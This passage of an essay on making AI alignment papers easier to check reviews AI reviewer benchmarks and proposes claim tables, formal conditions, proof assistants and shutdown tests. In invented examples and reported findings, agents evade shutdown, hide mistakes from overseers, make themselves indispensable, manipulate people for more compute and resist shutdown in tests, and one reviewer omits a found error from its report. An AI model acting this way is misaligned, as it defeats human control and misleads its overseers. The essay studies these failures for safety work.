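Trying a derivation is slow, and several groups have measured how well language models do related tasks. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning and ran twelve AI reviewers on them. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used real errors, including 109 that mathematicians had acknowledged in 100 of their own papers and 24 that expert referees had found in a set of 16 machine-written proofs.

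*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a step-by-step proof checker tested on 21 proofs. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test of AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. The rates below are for the best system in each test.

| Test | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81% | 13% of flags |
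| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 71% | 3% of flags |
| Barkallah and colleagues, refereed proofs, one run | 66% | 23% of flags |
| Barkallah and colleagues, mathematicians' papers, eight runs | About 60% | Several unmatched flags per paper, some perhaps correct |
| *Strict Step-Level Verification* | 10 of 10 flawed proofs | 3 of 11 sound proofs |
| *ProReviewer* | 27% | Not part of this test |

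The tests differ too much for a ranking. The winner in the last row used a small model and got credit only if it listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. In some of the cases it failed, it had noted the error in its log but left it out of the review.

Mathematical objections need the most checking. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, 30 per cent of the mathematical errors that the leading systems flagged in unaltered astrophysics papers were false alarms, as were 67 per cent of those flagged in machine learning papers. For general issues, such as a conflict between methods and results, the figure was 3 per cent. Models also often miss real errors. The best models in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) mostly scored between 60 and 65 out of 100 at judging whether proofs were valid, and their main weakness was accepting flawed ones.

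Some errors these systems catch closely resemble the gap. In one solution that Barkallah and colleagues examined, an early step proves that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, which is a stronger claim. Their method has a model rewrite the proof as separate blocks, each stating its premises and conclusion, and then check the blocks one at a time. The checker caught the error once it could compare the later claim with the earlier result. A reviewer could treat the sentence "the robot defers" as one more block, with the theorem as its premise.

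In one of its false alarms, the step-by-step checker rejected a proof that inverted certain entries of a matrix, because the stated condition allows those entries to be zero. The human expert had assumed that they are positive in practice. Counting the rejection as a mistake makes sense when grading proofs, but a reviewer looking for the gap would count it as a finding, because the result needs a condition that the text does not state.

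*RIGOURATE* (2026) presents a system that takes claims from a paper's abstract and introduction, retrieves the evidence for each, and scores how far the wording goes beyond it. The planted errors in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) include strengthened claims, such as changing "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods". A model can catch that change by comparing the sentence with the paper's results. Few alignment papers allow such an easy comparison. For example, nothing in Holtman's mathematics directly contradicts the sentence "a corrigible agent will not resist", so a reviewer has to work out that the formula permits tampering with the button whenever the agent gains by it.

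Models rarely do that sort of work unprompted. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask the coding agent Claude Code for a referee report, it found 29 per cent of the errors in the astrophysics papers. With detailed instructions, the same model with the same tools found 61 per cent and wrote 21 multi-line scripts to check calculations, up from none. It still never looked up any of the cited papers, although it had access to them.

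A clean report from such a reviewer is weak evidence of soundness. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), in which an economist used one AI system to attack claims developed with another, points out that failing to break a claim does not certify it. If both systems rely on the same flawed lemma, the error goes undetected.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports an average of 0.32 false statements per human-written review, compared with 0.03 to 0.17 for reviews by various AI models. The models may have lower rates simply because they engage with papers more superficially and so make fewer specific statements.

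Getting more reviews helps only if the reviewers don't all miss the same things. If two reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a fault, at least one will catch it 51 per cent of the time if they work independently, but only 30 per cent of the time if they always notice the same faults. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of reviews for a large machine learning conference, finds that reviews of the same paper have become less independent, in content as well as in wording. It is still unclear how much of this comes from reviewers' use of language models.

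## Practices that would close the gap

Authors could save reviewers much of this work by writing down how each description of an agent follows from the mathematics. Nobody seems to have run trials of practices like this, so the fairest way to judge one is by which of the documented faults it would have exposed and how much work it takes.

### A row for every promise

The most direct practice is a table that links every sentence about the agent's behaviour to the definition or theorem behind it. *Human Control* lends itself to such a table. In Carey and Everitt's model, the agent first acts and may influence a person, then she decides whether to request shutdown, and then the agent decides whether to comply. According to the abstract, a property called shutdown instructability has three consequences, and each has a formal counterpart:

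| Phrase in the abstract | What the paper proves | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| "appropriate shutdown behavior" | The agent shuts down whenever, given what the person can observe, continuing would be worse for her on average | It may also shut down needlessly |
| "retention of human autonomy" | Having the agent is at least as good for her on average as shutting it down, even if her values and behaviour change | The change must not make her less watchful |
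| "avoidance of user harm" | The outcome is worth at least 0 to her on average | Single outcomes can be much worse |

The last row would surprise many readers. Suppose a person gets a utility of 2 from nine runs in ten and −10 from the tenth, can't tell in advance which she will get, and gets 0 from shutdown. Her average is 0.8, so the agent counts as avoiding harm even though it harms her one time in ten. Carey and Everitt explain in a footnote that they assume her utility function already reflects any aversion to risk. A table would show that assumption next to the claim that the agent avoids harm.

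A table in Holtman's 2019 paper would have shown that only two of the six requirements had a full proof. In the "high utility" row of their paper's table, Yudkowsky and Soares would have had to mention the diagram that nobody knows how to construct in general. But a table only records an author's belief that a link exists, so in 2024 Harms could in good faith have entered his formula next to the word "obedient".

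Writing the table might take a day. The bigger drawback is that an author who finds an empty cell has to weaken or delete the corresponding sentence. The title needs a row too, because many people read only the title.

### One promise in three parts

A word such as "corrigible" covers too much for a single cell. Carey and Everitt define a variant of it by splitting it into three conditions:

- Obedience: if the person requests shutdown, the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is the shutdown. The "do" extends the condition to requests that she would never have made herself.
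- Vigilance: the agent ensures that she requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting it continue would be worse for her on average than stopping it.
- Caution: shutting the agent down does her no harm on average.

Such an agent provably benefits her. When continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The average outcome is therefore at least as good as if the agent always stopped, and caution means that always stopping is worth at least 0 on average.

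An author can show why each condition is there by giving an example of what goes wrong without it. The values here are invented:

| Missing condition | What the agent does | Value of continuing | Value of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Opens a new chat window when she asks it to stop | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Vigilance | Hides its mistakes, so she doesn't ask | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Caution | Makes a hospital's power supply depend on it, so she has no reason to ask | −4 | −10 | −4 |

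Carey and Everitt added a caution requirement to close the loophole in the last row, where an agent avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable. Critics of the off-switch game built up a similar list of failures between 2017 and 2025, mostly one paper at a time. This practice exposes conditions that an author knows about but has not emphasized, though not those she has never noticed, such as the rule that a person could only answer "go ahead" or "shut off". It also takes more work than a claim table, because each row needs a worked example.

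Splitting the promise into parts makes it possible to prove how they are related. For example, a chatbot might trick a person into giving the wrong instruction and then do the opposite of what she says. It would shut down exactly when it should, but it would still do the opposite if she changed her mind and simply wanted it to obey her. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is at least as good for her as shutdown under every change of mind that leaves her vigilance intact. Readers can therefore see how much stronger the claim "she is in control" is than "it shuts down when it should".

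The definitions don't include a method for building the agent. Vigilance and caution both depend on what outcomes are really worth to the person, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who knew this could build an agent to maximise that value. They also point out that an agent could meet all three conditions while manipulating the person in other ways. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power.

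### Names for formal notions

"Shutdown instructability" is an ugly name, but readers won't assume they already know what it means. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) warn against suggestive definitions, such as calling a training technique "curiosity". These give an everyday word a technical meaning, and the word brings associations that nobody has argued for. They add that once such a term is in use, later papers will confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it.

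By this standard, the names of Carey and Everitt's three conditions are worse than the name of the property they jointly define. For example, an agent that would take wild risks if left running still counts as "cautious" as long as stopping it does no harm.

As a compromise, Alex Turner writes POWER in his papers for the quantity he defines and "power" for the everyday notion, then argues separately that the first is a reasonable stand-in for the second. When he recommended this to Holtman in 2021, Holtman objected that it departs too far from normal mathematical writing, and that people who dislike a definition will complain about it whether or not the term is in capitals. By then Holtman had started avoiding the word "corrigibility" in his technical papers as much as he could.

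Holtman is right that capitals can't fix a poor definition. They solve a smaller problem by showing readers which sense of a word the author means in a given sentence, and they take almost no effort to use. But they don't help when someone reads the sentence aloud, and they mark only one word. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* spells "power" the ordinary way in its title, and much of the misunderstanding came from "tend to", which capitals would not have clarified. A new name prevents misreading better, though it makes a paper harder to find and discuss.

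### Small tests and later warnings

An author can also publish a short program that finds the best policy in a tiny world and checks whether that policy matches the prose description. Such a program would have exposed the flaw in Harms's formula, as long as it also scored rules that nobody would want.

The choice of cases matters more than the code. In an example from a comment under Harms's essay, an AI forces a person to order pizza, whatever she values. Her power correctly comes out as 0, so a program that tested only this case would have reported success. Even a complete search covers only the tiny world and doesn't show what a trained network will do. For a game with a few states, the work should take hours, so this is one of the quickest ways to discover that an optimal policy isn't the behaviour described.

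When someone finds a fault after publication, the author can add a warning to the original. Harms put warnings on his 2024 essays with a link to the correction, and apologised to anyone he had misled. Turner added disclaimers to his first paper on power-seeking. A warning takes minutes to write, but it can't help until someone has found the fault, and readers of later work may not see it. Potham and Harms's 2025 paper cites the essay that contains the formula, but its readers won't see the warning unless they follow the citation or the paper carries its own.

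### What a proof assistant checks

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq are programs that check every step of a formal proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that they let a programmer write a specification and prove that the code always satisfies it, even in cases nobody thought to test. For a paper about an agent, a proof assistant would check that the theorem follows from the definitions. It cannot check that the definitions mean what the prose says, because it accepts the same proof whether the author names a definition "Defers" or "G0034".

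A proof assistant can approve a proof without exposing a faulty definition elsewhere in the paper. Under Nayebi's 2025 definition of a working off switch, the switch could never fail. A proof assistant could still have approved his proof that the agent waits for permission, which didn't use that definition. To find the fault, an author would have to try to prove that the switch fails in at least one state, which is impossible because the definitions imply the opposite. Trying to prove small theorems like this tests the definitions, but somebody has to think of the theorems first.

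Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how the company used Anthropic's model Claude to formalise 30 pages of mathematics on zero-knowledge protocols, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. The check exposed an overstatement in the source paper, which had called one protocol perfectly zero-knowledge. The protocol was only "statistically" zero-knowledge, meaning that it could leak a negligible amount, and even that guarantee held only against a verifier who follows the rules. Succinct found that setting the English theorems beside the Lean versions made them much easier to review. It also found that the "trusted base", the part that people have to check by reading, was harder to write than the proofs.

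Computer-checked proofs are becoming easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean in the process. The theorem's statement fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians agree on what it means, so a checked proof settles whether it is true. "The robot defers" has no agreed formal statement, and proving many of the candidates would be easier than deciding whether they capture what the phrase means. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the same point about software, arguing that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification, the model and the assumptions.

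Language models can also translate the statements, but less reliably. Human reviewers rejected about a third of one program's translations in Ospanov and colleagues' 2025 study, and the best checker that Qiu and colleagues tested in 2026 misjudged about one pair in six. Both studies used mathematical sentences. Sentences about noticing and deferring are vaguer, so authors should expect more errors and compare the two versions themselves.

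### A claim that states its limits

A recent software project offers a good model for wording. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the bounds of the proofs, which cover 239 test programs, called entry points, that feed input to a library. For any input under 64 MB, on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux, each program exits normally without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

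Each part of that claim shows where the guarantee ends. It doesn't cover a 65 MB file, a function that none of the test programs reaches, or a wrong answer that causes no crash. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*), but a reader needs only the claim to know what they establish.

Even so, Anthropic makes a broader promise in its introduction, which says that the world needs ways to prove code is "free of bugs" and that formal verification could provide this guarantee. The proofs exclude only certain kinds of bug. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. The difference matters to users. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an account of 105 million test runs on a program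 with Lean proofs. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs in places that the proofs did not cover.

"The robot defers because it is uncertain" can take the same bounded form:

Suppose an action is worth either +1 or −1 to a person, and a robot thinks +1 is more likely. In a one-round game, the robot expects a higher payoff from waiting for her decision than from acting alone if it estimates that the chance the action is harmful is greater than the chance she misjudges it plus the cost of asking her.

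For example, if the robot puts the chance of harm at 5 per cent and the person's chance of error at 10 per cent, it does better by acting alone, even though it is uncertain. The rewrite replaces "defers" with "waiting for her decision" and "because it is uncertain" with a comparison between two error rates. The words "by its own estimates" are there to warn readers that a robot with a bad model can be confident in a harmful action. The rewrite is much longer than the original, which is a drawback in an abstract. When asking carries no penalty, a shorter version is accurate enough: "In a one-round game, the robot waits for a person it considers less likely to err than itself."

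### Whether precision can come too early

Harms thinks finding a simple, natural concept that people can point to is more important than exactness, because explicit measures tend to blind people to better concepts nearby. His own work gives this worry some support. He first described a corrigible agent as one that reflects on itself as a flawed tool. When he sharpened the description to prepare for his formula, he dropped that phrase and put more weight on empowering the person. The formula contains nothing about flaws in the agent.

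In the same essay, Harms also warned that people with only a loose notion of corrigibility can picture a helpful human servant and overlook the problems. In a comment on another of his essays, he compared a one-sentence English definition to a checksum, a number used to check that a file was copied correctly. The sentence helps people who already have the concept check that it is the right one, but it doesn't give the concept to anyone else.

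The worry is a good reason not to train an agent on the first formula available, but a paper can still include a claim table, because a cell can say "not yet defined". Soares and colleagues did much the same in 2015 when they wrote that nobody was close to formalising an agent that understands it might be flawed, and this did not stop anyone from looking for a better concept. Writing a definition down also helps other people see what it leaves out. Gillen could point out that Harms's version of corrigibility no longer required self-knowledge, because Harms had spelled out its requirements.

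### When the behaviour comes from training

Developers train language models on examples and written principles, so some readers think that formal definitions hardly matter. One reviewer of *CAST* saw no clear use for formalism under current methods. Harms himself argued in 2024 that training on data might be more robust than relying heavily on formal analysis like his. They are right that a principle such as "accept shutdown" doesn't work like an objective in a theorem. The model's behavior depends on what it learned from the principle, which nobody can derive from the text.

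A definition is still useful, because testers can use it to decide what to measure. Carey and Everitt defined their conditions in terms of behaviour partly so that people could test them without access to the agent's internals. To test the obedience condition, testers would request shutdown at random moments, including in runs where nobody would otherwise have asked, and check that everything the agent had started also stopped. For caution, they would measure the damage that each shutdown does. Vigilance is harder to test because it depends on what is good for the person, but testers could plant a known harm and count how often the person notices it and asks the agent to stop.

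If an agent obeys all 300 such requests, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time, provided they drew the requests at random from the situations the claim covers. The theorem requires a failure rate of exactly 0, which no number of trials can establish. At a rate just under 1 per cent, an agent that receives a million requests could ignore nearly 10,000 of them.

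The tests also have to distinguish between descriptions that usually predict the same behavior. Harms gave the example of Alice, who eats ice cream to cheer herself up. One day she is sad and sends her agent out for groceries, and a sale leaves it with money to spare. An agent trained to do whatever Alice would want buys ice cream, but a corrigible one doesn't, because she hasn't asked for any. A test that used only direct orders could not distinguish the two agents.

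An explanation of why a model behaves as it does needs its own experiment. To support the claim that a model defers because it is uncertain, testers would have to change how certain it is and keep everything else the same. For instance, they could give it stronger evidence for its answer and see whether it defers less often. If it defers just as often, the claim that it defers may still be true, but the explanation is probably wrong.

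The model should also be able to avoid shutdown during the tests, because if it has no way to resist, its compliance is little evidence of what it would do if it could. The published claim should include the exact instructions given to the model, because in earlier shutdown tests, changing the wording sometimes reduced frequent resistance to almost none. Unlike a theorem, which remains true under its definitions, these results describe only one version of a model, so developers would have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain it.
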